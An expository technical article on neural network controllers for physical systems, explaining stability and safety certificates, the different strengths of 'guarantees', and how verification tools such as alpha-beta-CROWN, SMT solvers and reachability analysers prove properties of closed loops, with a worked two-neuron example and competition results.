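# Neural network controllers built with safety and performance guarantees, and why the finished system still has to be verified

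## Feedback loops, neural controllers and what a guarantee says

A neural network controller is a neural network that runs a physical system. At regular intervals, it takes in measurements such as position, speed or temperature and outputs the next command to the motors, valves or heaters. Engineers have trained such controllers for robot arms, walking robots, cars and power grids. A network can represent control rules far too complicated to write by hand, and these controllers often perform well in tests. But the rule is encoded in thousands or millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers what the controller will do in a situation the tests didn't cover.

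Control theory has long had tools for proving how a system will behave from every starting point in some range. In recent years researchers have combined these tools with neural network training, and several methods now produce a controller along with a proof that it is safe, stable or efficient. Whether such a proof is enough for the finished system depends on exactly what was proved and for which system.

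### The closed loop

Control engineers use the word plant for the physical system that they want to control, and also for the equations that stand for it. The state x is the list of numbers that, together with later inputs, determines how the plant will go on. For a cart balancing a pole these are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The action u is whatever the controller can set. A digital controller works in sampling steps: it reads the state, computes an action, holds that action for a fixed time, perhaps a hundredth of a second, and reads the state again. If x⁺ stands for the state one step later, the plant is a function x⁺ = f(x, u) and the controller is a function u = π(x). Connecting them gives a single map from each state to the next:

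x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) = g(x)

In open-loop control, commands follow a schedule fixed in advance. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that such commands cannot correct for a motor that delivers less torque than commanded or a gripper that picks up an object of unknown mass. A closed-loop, or feedback, controller measures the resulting change in motion and adjusts its commands.

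Feedback also makes the loop hard to judge from its parts. Each action changes the state that the controller reads next, so errors can build on one another. Knowing a fact about the network alone, such as a limit on its output, is therefore not enough to determine how the plant will behave.

### A loop with two neurons

A plant whose state is a single number is enough to show most of what matters:

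x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u

Left alone, with u = 0, the state grows by a tenth at every step. The target is x = 0. The controller pushes back in proportion to the state, but its actuator has a limit of 1 in either direction:

u = clamp(−3x, −1, 1)

The clamp replaces any value above 1 with 1 and any value below −1 with −1. This controller is a small neural network with two neurons, u = −1 + ReLU(1 − 3x) − ReLU(−3x − 1), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0 and is the standard building block of such networks.

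When |x| is at most 1/3, the clamp has no effect, so u = −3x and x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.3x = 0.8x. Each step removes a fifth of the distance to zero. Above 1/3, the action stays at its limit of −1, and x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.1. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives x⁺ − 1 = 1.1(x − 1), so the distance from 1 grows by a tenth at each step. A state between 1/3 and 1 therefore moves down, slowly at first, until it reaches 1/3 or below, and then shrinks toward zero. A state above 1 grows without bound. At exactly 1, the plant's growth and the controller's action cancel, so the state stays where it is. Negative states behave the same way with the signs reversed.

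| Start | After 20 steps | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 1.07 | 4.04 |
| 1.2 | 2.35 | 61.9 |

So the loop has three equilibria, at −1, 0 and 1, and the state converges to zero exactly when it starts with |x| below 1. More training would not enlarge that range, because above x = 1 the plant adds more than 0.1 at each step and the actuator can subtract at most 0.1.

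The actuator limit is easy to leave out of the analysis. An engineer who used u = −3x without the clamp would get x⁺ = 0.8x everywhere and wrongly conclude that the state converges from every start. *Physical AI* warns more generally, in discussing classical optimal controllers, that clipping a command after computing it changes the closed loop and can invalidate the analysis.

### What training and testing leave open

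Most neural controllers are trained by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in a simulator and collects a numerical reward r at each step. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In imitation learning, the network copies the recorded actions of an expert, which may be a human operator or a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The optimiser reduces the average difference between the network's actions and the expert's. Both objectives are averages over the states visited in training, so a controller can score very well on either and still fail from a small set of starting states.

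Simulation after training has the same limit. One failing run refutes the claim that a controller is safe from every start in a range, but successful runs establish safety only for the starts they used and for as long as they lasted. In the table above, a test of 20 steps from 1.01 ends at 1.07, which looks harmless, but the state later diverges. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) holds that safety-critical uses need guarantees that testing alone cannot supply. Learned proofs have the same difficulty because, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) notes, training uses finitely many samples, while stability has to hold over the entire domain.

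### Four kinds of property

A set of states is forward invariant if the closed loop never leaves it after entering. Most safety proofs use a forward invariant set that contains all the permitted starting states and none of the unsafe ones, so no trajectory from a permitted start can ever reach an unsafe state. In the two-neuron loop, the interval from −0.9 to 0.9 is forward invariant. If disturbances act on the plant, the useful property is robust invariance, which *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) defines as invariance under every disturbance in a prescribed set.

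A reach-avoid property adds a goal to the safety requirement. From every permitted start, the state must enter a goal set within finite time and avoid the unsafe set on the way. For example, from any start with |x| up to 0.9, the two-neuron loop reaches |x| ≤ 0.1 within 26 steps, and |x| never exceeds 0.9. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, note that a reach-while-avoid proof does not cover what happens after arrival, so the state may leave the goal set and then enter the unsafe set. They define a stronger property, with its own conditions, to exclude this.

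Stability describes a system's long-run behavior. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close to it stay close and converge to it. Its region of attraction is the set of all starting states whose trajectories converge to it. A stability claim is of little use unless it specifies this region, since the region could be tiny. For the two-neuron loop, the region of attraction of zero is the open interval from −1 to 1. The closed interval is forward invariant but is not a region of attraction, because a state at 1 stays at 1. Stability does not imply safety. *Physical AI* gives the example of a stable robot that passes through an obstacle on its way to the goal. If the states between 0.5 and 0.55 were unsafe in the two-neuron loop, a trajectory starting at 0.9 would converge to zero but still violate safety at step 16, when the state is 0.54.

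Performance guarantees quantify how well the loop behaves. One kind bounds a total penalty, usually summed over time, for distance from the target and control effort. If the two-neuron loop starts at a state x₀ within 1/3 of zero, its squared states add up to x₀²/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8x₀².

The other kind bounds the effect of disturbances. With a disturbance w, the plant becomes x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u + w. If the state starts at zero and stays within 1/3, the size of the state signal (the square root of its summed squares) is at most 5 times the size of the disturbance signal. The factor 5 is called the gain. Dissipativity, which uses an energy-like storage function, is a common way to prove such bounds. *Physical AI* cautions that a gain bound holds for the chosen model and signals and is not a probability of success in an arbitrary environment.

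Disturbances also shrink the safe region. With |w| up to 0.02 at every step, the two-neuron loop can keep the state within 0.8 but no longer within 0.9, because a constant disturbance of 0.02 pushes a state that starts at 0.85 outward past 1.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

When a loop has infinitely many trajectories, it is impossible to follow them all. A property can instead be proved with a certificate, which is a function that assigns a number to each state. If these numbers satisfy a few inequalities, checked for single steps, the property holds for whole trajectories.

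The certificate for stability is a Lyapunov function V. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step. Li and colleagues state the condition for sampled systems as

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x), for some κ > 0 and every x in a forward invariant set S.

Then S lies inside the region of attraction. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) compares V to stored energy. V forms a surface over the state space, and a trajectory traced on that surface runs downhill to the lowest point, which is the target. For the two-neuron loop, V(x) = x² works. On the interval from −0.9 to 0.9, each step multiplies V by at most (0.89/0.9)², about 0.978, so κ = 0.022 is enough. On the interval from −0.99 to 0.99, the largest κ that works is about 0.002, and it goes to zero as the interval approaches the full region. Proofs of this kind can therefore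 cover any smaller interval, but no single κ works for the whole region of attraction.

S must be forward invariant because a trajectory can leave a box even if V falls at every state in it, and nothing has been proved about the states outside. The usual remedy is to define S as a sublevel set, meaning all states in the box where V(x) is below some threshold, and to check that the next state from each of them stays in the box. Because V falls, the next state is also below the threshold and therefore in S. Edwards and colleagues distinguish between showing that some region of attraction exists, which a Lyapunov function does by itself, and showing that the region contains a given set of starting states, which requires a threshold whose sublevel set includes all of them.

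The certificate for safety is a barrier function h, which is zero or positive on the states counted as safe and negative on the unsafe ones. In the discrete-time form used in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025), the condition is

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α) h(x), with α between 0 and 1 and above 0.

If h is nonnegative now, it stays nonnegative at every later step, though it may shrink. (Some authors, including Edwards and colleagues, use the opposite sign.) For the two-neuron loop, h(x) = 0.9 − |x| is a barrier function because |x| never grows inside the interval. The function 1 − |x| is one too, even though it admits the states ±1, which never converge, so a barrier function doesn't show whether states converge.

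In continuous time, it is enough to check that the motion points inward at the boundary of the safe set. In discrete time, that check is too weak because the state can cross the boundary from one sample to the next without landing on it. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, therefore require the discrete-time condition to hold at every state with h(x) ≥ 0. If the safe set consists of several separate pieces, a discrete-time trajectory can also jump from one piece to another, as *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes.

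If a candidate function satisfies the certificate's inequalities, the loop is proven safe or stable, depending on the certificate. If the function fails them, the loop may still have that property, and another function may prove it.

### Three meanings of "guaranteed"

Researchers use "guarantee" for claims of quite different strength. In the strictest sense, a guaranteed property is true by construction, meaning the method can only produce controllers that have it. For example, a network whose last operation clamps its output to a limit never commands more than that limit, whatever its weights are. More ambitious methods compute a whole control strategy from a model and a formal specification, in a way that ensures the strategy satisfies the specification. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) describes this "correct-by-construction"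 approach and lists as one advantage that the controller doesn't need to be examined by hand afterwards.

However, such a guarantee applies only to the object that the method constructed. For example, *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (2023) first computes a correct controller as a large table, then stores the table in a neural network to save memory. The network does not reproduce every entry, so the correctness guarantee is lost unless an extra component corrects the network's output.

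Many neural methods instead rely on a proof after training. Training produces a candidate controller and a candidate certificate, with no assurance about either, and a separate program then tries to prove the inequalities over the whole region. Cao and colleagues first screen their candidates on sampled states, which rejects bad ones with little computation, but they state that passing the screen "provides no guarantee". The guarantee comes from the verifier, so it can be trusted only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a false statement as proved. *Physical AI* likewise notes that writing the certificate V as a neural network does not change what the theorem requires.

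In its weakest sense, a guarantee is a claim supported by samples, with a stated probability. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 starts at random from the interval between −1.001 and 1.001, runs the two-neuron loop from each for long enough to tell whether it converges, and finds that every run does. Standard statistics then allow the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 0.3 per cent of starts fail. The claim is true, since only starts beyond ±1 diverge and they make up about 0.1 per cent of the interval. But all of them diverge, and there is about a 37 per cent chance that a sample of 1,000 includes none of them. The 0.3 per cent bound also depends on how the tester drew the starts, so it no longer applies if the plant in use tends to start near the edge. Sample-based methods are attractive where nobody has equations for the plant. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*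 (2025), for example, builds neural certificates using only a finite number of trajectories.

These probabilities differ from those for a plant with random transitions. For such a plant, Yin and colleagues write the typical guarantee as P(the loop satisfies the specification) ≥ 1 − ε, where ε measures chance in the plant's own behaviour. One can prove this bound exactly from a model, without sampling. The plant in the two-neuron test has no randomness, and the uncertainty comes entirely from having tried only some of the starting points.

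A guarantee in any of these senses depends on its assumptions. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists the main ones, which concern the dynamics, the validity of the certificate, the uncertainty in the model, and whether the optimisation problems that some controllers solve while running have a solution. The specification is also an assumption. A barrier function covers a fixed set of unsafe states, and *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a new obstacle can invalidate a certificate that was correct at installation.

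### Synthesis and post-synthesis verification

Synthesis means producing a controller, by training or by construction, with a required property as a goal or constraint. Post-synthesis verification means a separate proof or analysis that the finished controller and the plant together have that property. Yin and colleagues describe verification as checking a given closed loop, whereas in synthesis the controller that closes the loop still has to be found.

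Synthesis and verification often overlap in practice, because many synthesis methods contain a verifier. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) notes that a given controller normally needs formal verification, and then trains the controller and barrier function jointly, so that the controller comes with a certificate. A check made during synthesis can be as rigorous as one made afterwards, but it applies to the deployed system only if it covered that system's final weights, plant and limits on the action.

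Some certificates, called control Lyapunov functions and control barrier functions, prove only that a suitable action exists at every state. Others prove that the particular network chooses suitable actions, which is what Edwards and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both verify. The two-neuron plant shows why the difference matters. For every nonzero state with |x| below 1, some allowed action makes x² fall, so x² is a valid control Lyapunov function there. If training had ended with a gain of −0.5 instead of −3, x² would still be a valid control Lyapunov function, but the loop near zero would be x⁺ = 1.05x, which diverges from every start except zero itself.

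The case-by-case calculation for the two-neuron loop is itself a post-synthesis verification. It uses the plant and the finished weights, regardless of how the weights were obtained. If someone retrains the network, the calculation has to be repeated.

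## How a verifier proves a property of a given closed loop

The two-neuron loop was easy to analyse by cases because its clamp is either inactive or stuck at −1 or 1, and in each case the next state follows a straight-line formula. A network with 100 ReLU neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Many never occur, but in a large network the rest are still too many to check one by one. Verifiers instead compute bounds that hold for a whole region of states, and divide the region only where the bounds are too loose.

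### From a control property to an inequality on a box

The program α,β-CROWN, whose developers work mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, checks statements of the form

F(x) > 0 for every x in a box B.

A box gives each state variable a lower and an upper limit. F can chain together the controller, the plant's equations and a certificate, so the statement can cover the whole loop. Li and colleagues, who belong to the development team, explain how to write control properties in this form.

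For a region of attraction, the difficulty is that the Lyapunov proof concerns a sublevel set S, the states in B with V(x) < ρ, and S is rarely a box. Requiring V to fall everywhere in B would be too strict, because V may rise in corners that no trajectory from S ever visits. The check therefore excuses those corners. At every x in B, it demands

[V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B] or V(x) ≥ ρ.

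States with V(x) ≥ ρ lie outside S and satisfy the condition automatically. For states in S, the condition requires that V decreases and that the next state stays in the box. These are the two requirements of the Lyapunov proof, so verifying the condition shows that S lies inside the region of attraction.

For the two-neuron loop, the box B runs from −1.2 to 1.2, with V(x) = x², ρ = 0.81 and κ = 0.02. At x = 1.1 the next state is 1.11, so V rises, and a check requiring V to fall at every state in the box would fail. The condition above still holds at x = 1.1 because V(1.1) = 1.21 is greater than ρ. It also holds at every other state in the box, which proves that all states with |x| < 0.9 converge to zero.

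An "or" holds at a state if the larger of the two margins is positive, and the verifier splits an "and" into two separate checks. With n state variables, g(x) ∈ B amounts to 2n inequalities, so the whole condition becomes 2n + 1 checks, each with "or V(x) ≥ ρ" attached.

V cannot strictly decrease at the target, because it is zero there both before and after the step. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance in discrete time. In continuous time, they exclude a small sublevel set around the target. The proof then shows that every trajectory from the large set enters the small one in finite time and stays there, but not that it converges to the target.

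The verifier treats disturbances as extra inputs, so the box covers every combination of state x and disturbance w. Suppose V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w) at each step, where ψ(w) measures the size of the disturbance and never exceeds κρ. If V starts at ρ or below, it stays there, because (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ.

### An invariance proof with intervals

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound an expression over a box. It replaces each quantity with its range and computes the range of every sum or product from the ranges of its parts.

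To prove that |x| ≤ 0.9 is forward invariant for the two-neuron loop, the verifier has to show that x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u stays between −0.9 and 0.9 whenever x does. For x in [0, 0.9], the term 1.1x lies in [0, 0.99]. The clamp's input −3x lies in [−2.7, 0], so u lies in [−1, 0] and 0.1u in [−0.1, 0]. Adding the two ranges puts the next state in [−0.1, 0.99].

Since 0.99 is more than 0.9, this doesn't prove the claim. It doesn't refute it either, because no state in the interval moves to 0.99. That figure combines x = 0.9 with u = 0, but the controller outputs 0 only at x = 0. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, even though both depend on the same x.

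Splitting the interval at 0.45 limits the damage:

| Piece | Range of 1.1x | Range of 0.1u | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.45] | [0, 0.495] | [−0.1, 0] | [−0.1, 0.495] |
| [0.45, 0.9] | [0.495, 0.99] | −0.1 exactly | [0.395, 0.89] |

In the upper piece, −3x is at most −1.35, so the clamp holds u at −1 throughout. Both pieces now map into the interval from −0.9 to 0.9. Negative states mirror the positive ones, so the same bounds hold with the signs reversed. This proves the claim for infinitely many states using only a few additions.

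Splitting cannot prove a false claim. For |x| ≤ 1.05, the piece from 0.525 to 1.05 has an upper bound of 1.055, and further splitting cannot lower that bound because the state 1.05 moves to 1.055.

### Linear bound propagation

α,β-CROWN keeps track of how each quantity depends on x, which intervals do not. It encloses each operation between two straight lines instead of two constants, and developers call this pair of lines a linear relaxation. The calculation has three stages.

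1. Relax each operation. If a ReLU's input z lies in [ℓ, m], there are two easy cases: for ℓ ≥ 0 the output equals z, and for m ≤ 0 it equals 0. When the range includes both signs, the bounds are αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ m(z − ℓ)/(m − ℓ), where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Similar lines enclose a sine, and planes enclose a product of two variables, so the plant's equations can go through the same procedure as the network.
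2. Work backward from F to x. F is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs. For a lower bound on F, the program substitutes the lower line for each output with a positive weight and the upper line for each output with a negative weight. It then expresses that layer's inputs through the layer before, and repeats until only x is left. The result is an affine lower bound, F(x) ≥ a·x + b, valid everywhere in the box.
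3. Take the minimum over the box. An affine function is smallest at a corner, where each variable with a positive coefficient sits at its lower limit and each variable with a negative coefficient at its upper limit. If the value at that corner is positive, then F is positive on the entire box.

The lines in the first stage depend on ℓ and m, the limits of each neuron's input. The program finds these limits by running the same procedure on the part of the computation that leads up to that neuron.

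For the two-neuron loop, writing out the network gives

x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.1 + 0.1·ReLU(1 − 3x) − 0.1·ReLU(−3x − 1).

This time take the full interval from −0.9 to 0.9. The quantity to keep positive is F(x) = 0.9 − x⁺, so an upper bound on x⁺ is needed. The first neuron's input ranges over [−1.7, 3.7], and its upper line is 3.7(2.7 − 3x)/5.4, or about 1.85 − 2.056x. The other neuron has a minus sign in front, so its lower line applies, and with α = 0 that line is simply 0. Together they give

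x⁺ ≤ 0.894x + 0.085,

which is largest at x = 0.9, where it equals 0.89. By symmetry x⁺ is at least −0.89. Linear bounds therefore prove the claim in one pass, with no splitting.

The choice of α mattered, because with α = 1 for the second neuron, the upper bound at x = 0.9 would have been 1.26, which is too high to prove the property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically, using gradient ascent to raise the final bound. One pass of bound propagation takes about as long as one gradient computation in training. The bounds are differentiable, so a training method can use them as its objective.

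### Branch-and-bound

In larger loops the errors from the relaxations add up, and one pass over the whole box usually doesn't settle whether the property holds. The program then keeps a list of boxes on which the property is still unproven. It computes a lower bound on F for each box, removes the boxes where that bound is positive, splits each remaining box in two and adds the halves to the list. When the list is empty, the property holds on the original box. Splitting helps because the bounding lines are tighter on smaller boxes, and the inputs to many ReLUs no longer change sign there, which makes their relaxations exact.

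The program can split a box by halving its longest side, but Li and colleagues usually cut along the variable with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − ℓᵢ), the size of its coefficient in the affine bound times the length of its side, because that variable contributes most to the spread of the bound. The program can also leave the box whole and split on a neuron, treating "active" and "inactive" as separate cases. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once.

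Before attempting a proof, the program searches for a counterexample by running gradient descent on F from many starting states. A run ends with a proof, a concrete state that violates the property, or, if time runs out, no answer.

Splitting on states takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Cutting every side into ten pieces produces 100 boxes for two state variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. Branch-and-bound avoids the full grid by splitting only where necessary, but it still needs many small boxes where the property holds only by a small margin. Much current work aims to improve this stage. Kaulen and colleagues report that a new technique in α,β-CROWN, which uses computed bounds to remove the parts of a box that are already proved, can reduce the number of subproblems and the running time by over half on neural Lyapunov functions.

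### SMT solvers, integer programming and sums of squares

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for a state that satisfies the negation of the claim. If it establishes that none exists, the claim is true. The solver dReal handles formulas with polynomials, exponentials and trigonometric functions. It starts with a box of states and repeatedly removes parts where some constraint cannot hold. An "unsatisfiable" result proves the claim. The other possible result means only that a slightly loosened version of the formula has a solution, so the counterexample dReal returns may be spurious.

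Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, applied dReal to a simulated car that follows a straight path at constant speed. The state has two variables, the distance from the path and the error in heading, and a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons steers the car. They fitted a quadratic candidate function to simulated trajectories, then used dReal to search the domain outside the starting set for any state where the function did not decrease. Each counterexample led to a new simulation and a new candidate. Once no counterexample remained, they used further queries to confirm that a level set of the function separated the starting states from the unsafe ones. This made the function a barrier certificate, which proves safety for unlimited time. With only two state variables, the method could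 handle networks of up to a thousand neurons.

Mixed-integer programming represents a ReLU network exactly. Each neuron gets a variable s that is 0 when the neuron is inactive and 1 when it is active. For an input z in [ℓ, m] with ℓ < 0 < m, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ m·s, y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − s).

A solver then maximises the violation of the property over all states and all settings of the switches. For the two-neuron loop on |x| ≤ 0.9, it would return a largest next state of exactly 0.89. Every part of the problem, including the plant and the certificate, has to be piecewise linear, or someone has to approximate it and account for the error.

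Sum-of-squares programming proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, which it finds with semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices. The method can handle a ReLU because y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to the polynomial constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The matrices grow quickly with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomials.

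Li and colleagues, who develop a competing tool, find that all three approaches scale poorly, largely because they make little use of graphics processors. The competition results below are consistent with this finding. The approaches also overlap. α,β-CROWN itself uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, and NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, combines the logical search of an SMT solver with bounds on the network.

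### Reachable sets

Reachability tools need no certificate. They compute which states the loop can reach from a set of initial states. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Shao, 2023) defines the reachable set R(t) as all states that the loop can be in at time t. R(t) can rarely be computed exactly, so the tools compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states at any time up to T, the loop is safe until T. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the loop may be unable to reach them.

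For each sampling step, the tool encloses all actions that the network can output for the current set of states. It then encloses the plant's motion under those actions until the next sample, which gives the set of states for the next step. The tools differ mainly in the shapes they use. NNV uses star sets, which are linear images of polyhedra, and CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose curved boundaries fit nonlinear motion more closely. Because a sigmoid function solves a differential equation, Verisig can rewrite the network as part of the plant and analyze both with an existing program for differential equations. POLAR encloses the network and the plant in Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added error interval.

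Any overestimate in one step becomes part of the starting set for the next. For example, when the two-neuron loop is analysed using intervals without splitting, the starting set [0, 0.9] leads to a computed set of [−0.1, 0.99] after one step and [−0.21, 1.12] after two. The second set contains states above 1, which would diverge, so the computed bounds can never shrink back to the true ones. After ten steps the computed set is [−1.59, 3.47], whereas the true states lie between 0 and 0.74.

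A faster controller is harder to verify because it takes more steps in the same number of seconds. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point out that sampling more often usually improves control but shrinks the region that existing methods can prove safe. Earlier proofs for their case study, an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, covered only a controller that acts once per second. They replace the network with local linear models, each with an error margin wide enough to cover the network's true output, and analyse a controller that acts continuously.

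Every step takes more computation when the network is larger. Xiang and Shao therefore substitute a smaller network, compute the largest difference between the two networks' outputs, and widen the computed range of actions to allow for it. This cut the verification time significantly for a cruise controller.

A property proved up to time T may not hold afterwards. A reachability tool could prove that the two-neuron loop stays below 1.2 for 20 steps from every starting state between 1.01 and 1.02, even though all of these trajectories eventually diverge.

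A verifier can extend the result to unlimited time by showing that the set computed for some later sampling instant fits inside the initial set, because the argument then repeats forever. The interval proof above needs only one step, which takes every state in |x| ≤ 0.9 into |x| ≤ 0.89. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues instead divide the state space into finitely many cells and use reachability over one time step to find each cell's possible successors. They then collect successors until no new cell appears, so a trajectory that starts in the collected cells never leaves them.

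### Hardness

Verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to run in time polynomial in the network's size. Kaulen and colleagues describe how one of the competition's benchmarks turns a 3-SAT formula, a standard logic puzzle with true-or-false variables, into a network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One half of the network computes whether the formula is true, and the other half outputs a positive number if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first half's output at least 1 and the second half's output zero. A verifier that was fast on every such network could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

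These results describe the worst case, so no tool can guarantee an answer within a reasonable time. But networks trained for control may be far easier to verify, and verifiers return an answer for many of them in seconds.

The general problem is undecidable over unlimited time, meaning that no algorithm can decide, for every loop with a ReLU network, whether a given starting state ever leads to a given unsafe set. This is because a ReLU network can represent any continuous piecewise-linear map, and such maps with just two state variables can simulate any computer program. A certificate that passes its checks still proves safety for all time, but no general procedure can find one for every safe loop.

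### Competition results

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. In 2025 seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN came first overall, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, third. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. Most of the problems concern networks in isolation, and many concern images, but Kaulen and colleagues list several from control:

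| Problem set | Property | Inputs | Network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Lyapunov stability of a planar quadrotor | 6 | 275 parameters |
| cersyve | Neural certificates for control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters |
| ACAS Xu | Advice to aircraft on a collision course | 5 | 300 neurons |

In the quadrotor problems, a small ReLU network replaces the vehicle's equations of motion so that tools without support for sines and cosines can be used. A proof then applies to that network rather than to the original equations. The ACAS Xu problems cover only the network's outputs, not the aircraft's motion. When researchers first posed them, verification took from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. At VNN-COMP 2025, each tool had 116 seconds for each of the 186 instances.

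Another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for complete loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four reachability tools on twelve benchmarks, all run on the same 64-core server. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models for the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. The table shows how many seconds three of the tools took to produce a proof on some of the benchmarks. A dash means the tool produced no proof for the full set of starting states.

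| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | 20 | – | 67 | 825 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | 412 | 135 | – |
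| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | – | – | – |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | – | – | – |

The number of state variables explains only part of the difficulty. CORA verified the twelve-variable quadrotor in half a minute, but no tool verified the cart and pole for the full set of starting states. The cart and pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent steps make the computed sets too loose. CORA succeeded with a smaller set of starting states, 40 per cent as wide in each of the four variables and so about 2.6 per cent of the volume. The docking plant is linear, but its safety rule is nonlinear because the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

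How a controller was trained can affect verification time as much as the plant does. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other.

Many of these proofs cover small regions. The starting set for attitude control is 0.01 wide in each of its six variables. On the quadrotor, where the full starting set is 0.8 wide in six variables, JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each width to a hundredth of its original size. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons. The same twelve benchmarks were used in 2025, and the list of solved and unsolved cases barely changed, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

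Refuting a claim can take much less computing time than proving it, because one failing trajectory is enough. Three tools showed within seven seconds that the controller of a twelve-variable airplane model violates its specification.

The fourth tool, immrax, analyses a controller that reacts continuously instead of once per sampling step. For the single pendulum, it found a trajectory that breaks the specification, while the other three proved that the sampled controller satisfies it. These results can both hold because they concern different closed loops built from the same network and pendulum.

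## Controllers designed through matrix inequalities

Bound propagation takes a trained network and bounds its output over one box of states at a time. An older technique from control theory replaces each neuron with a simple inequality, then establishes the stability of the whole control loop with a condition on a single matrix. This analysis is coarser, but for small networks a solver can check the condition quickly enough for it to be enforced during training.

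### One inequality per neuron

Let z be a neuron's input and y its output. For ReLU and tanh, y always lies between 0 and z, so the graph of the function stays between the lines y = 0 and y = z. Control engineers say that such a function lies in the sector [0, 1]. More generally, a function lies in the sector [a, b] if

(y − az)(bz − y) ≥ 0 for every input z.

A neuron whose input stays in a limited range satisfies a tighter sector bound. For example, tanh lies in the sector [0.76, 1] for inputs between −1 and 1.

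Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, apply these bounds to a linear plant, x⁺ = Ax + Bu. They measure all signals from their values at the target. The action u and each neuron's input zᵢ are then linear functions of the state x and the vector y of all neuron outputs, because everything in the network except the activation functions is linear. The candidate Lyapunov function is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a positive definite matrix, which makes V positive away from the target. The loop is stable if some P and some numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 satisfy

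(Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu) − xᵀPx + Σ λᵢ(yᵢ − aᵢzᵢ)(bᵢzᵢ − yᵢ) < 0 for all (x, y) other than zero.

The first two terms are the change in V over one step. In the real loop the sum is never negative, so V has to fall.

In the inequality, x and y are independent variables, and the exact shape of the activation functions does not appear. The left side is therefore a quadratic form in x and y with a symmetric coefficient matrix M, and it is negative for all nonzero (x, y) exactly when M is negative definite. If the network's weights are fixed, the entries of M depend linearly on P and the λᵢ, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality. Semidefinite programming, which also underlies sum-of-squares proofs, can search for P and the λᵢ efficiently.

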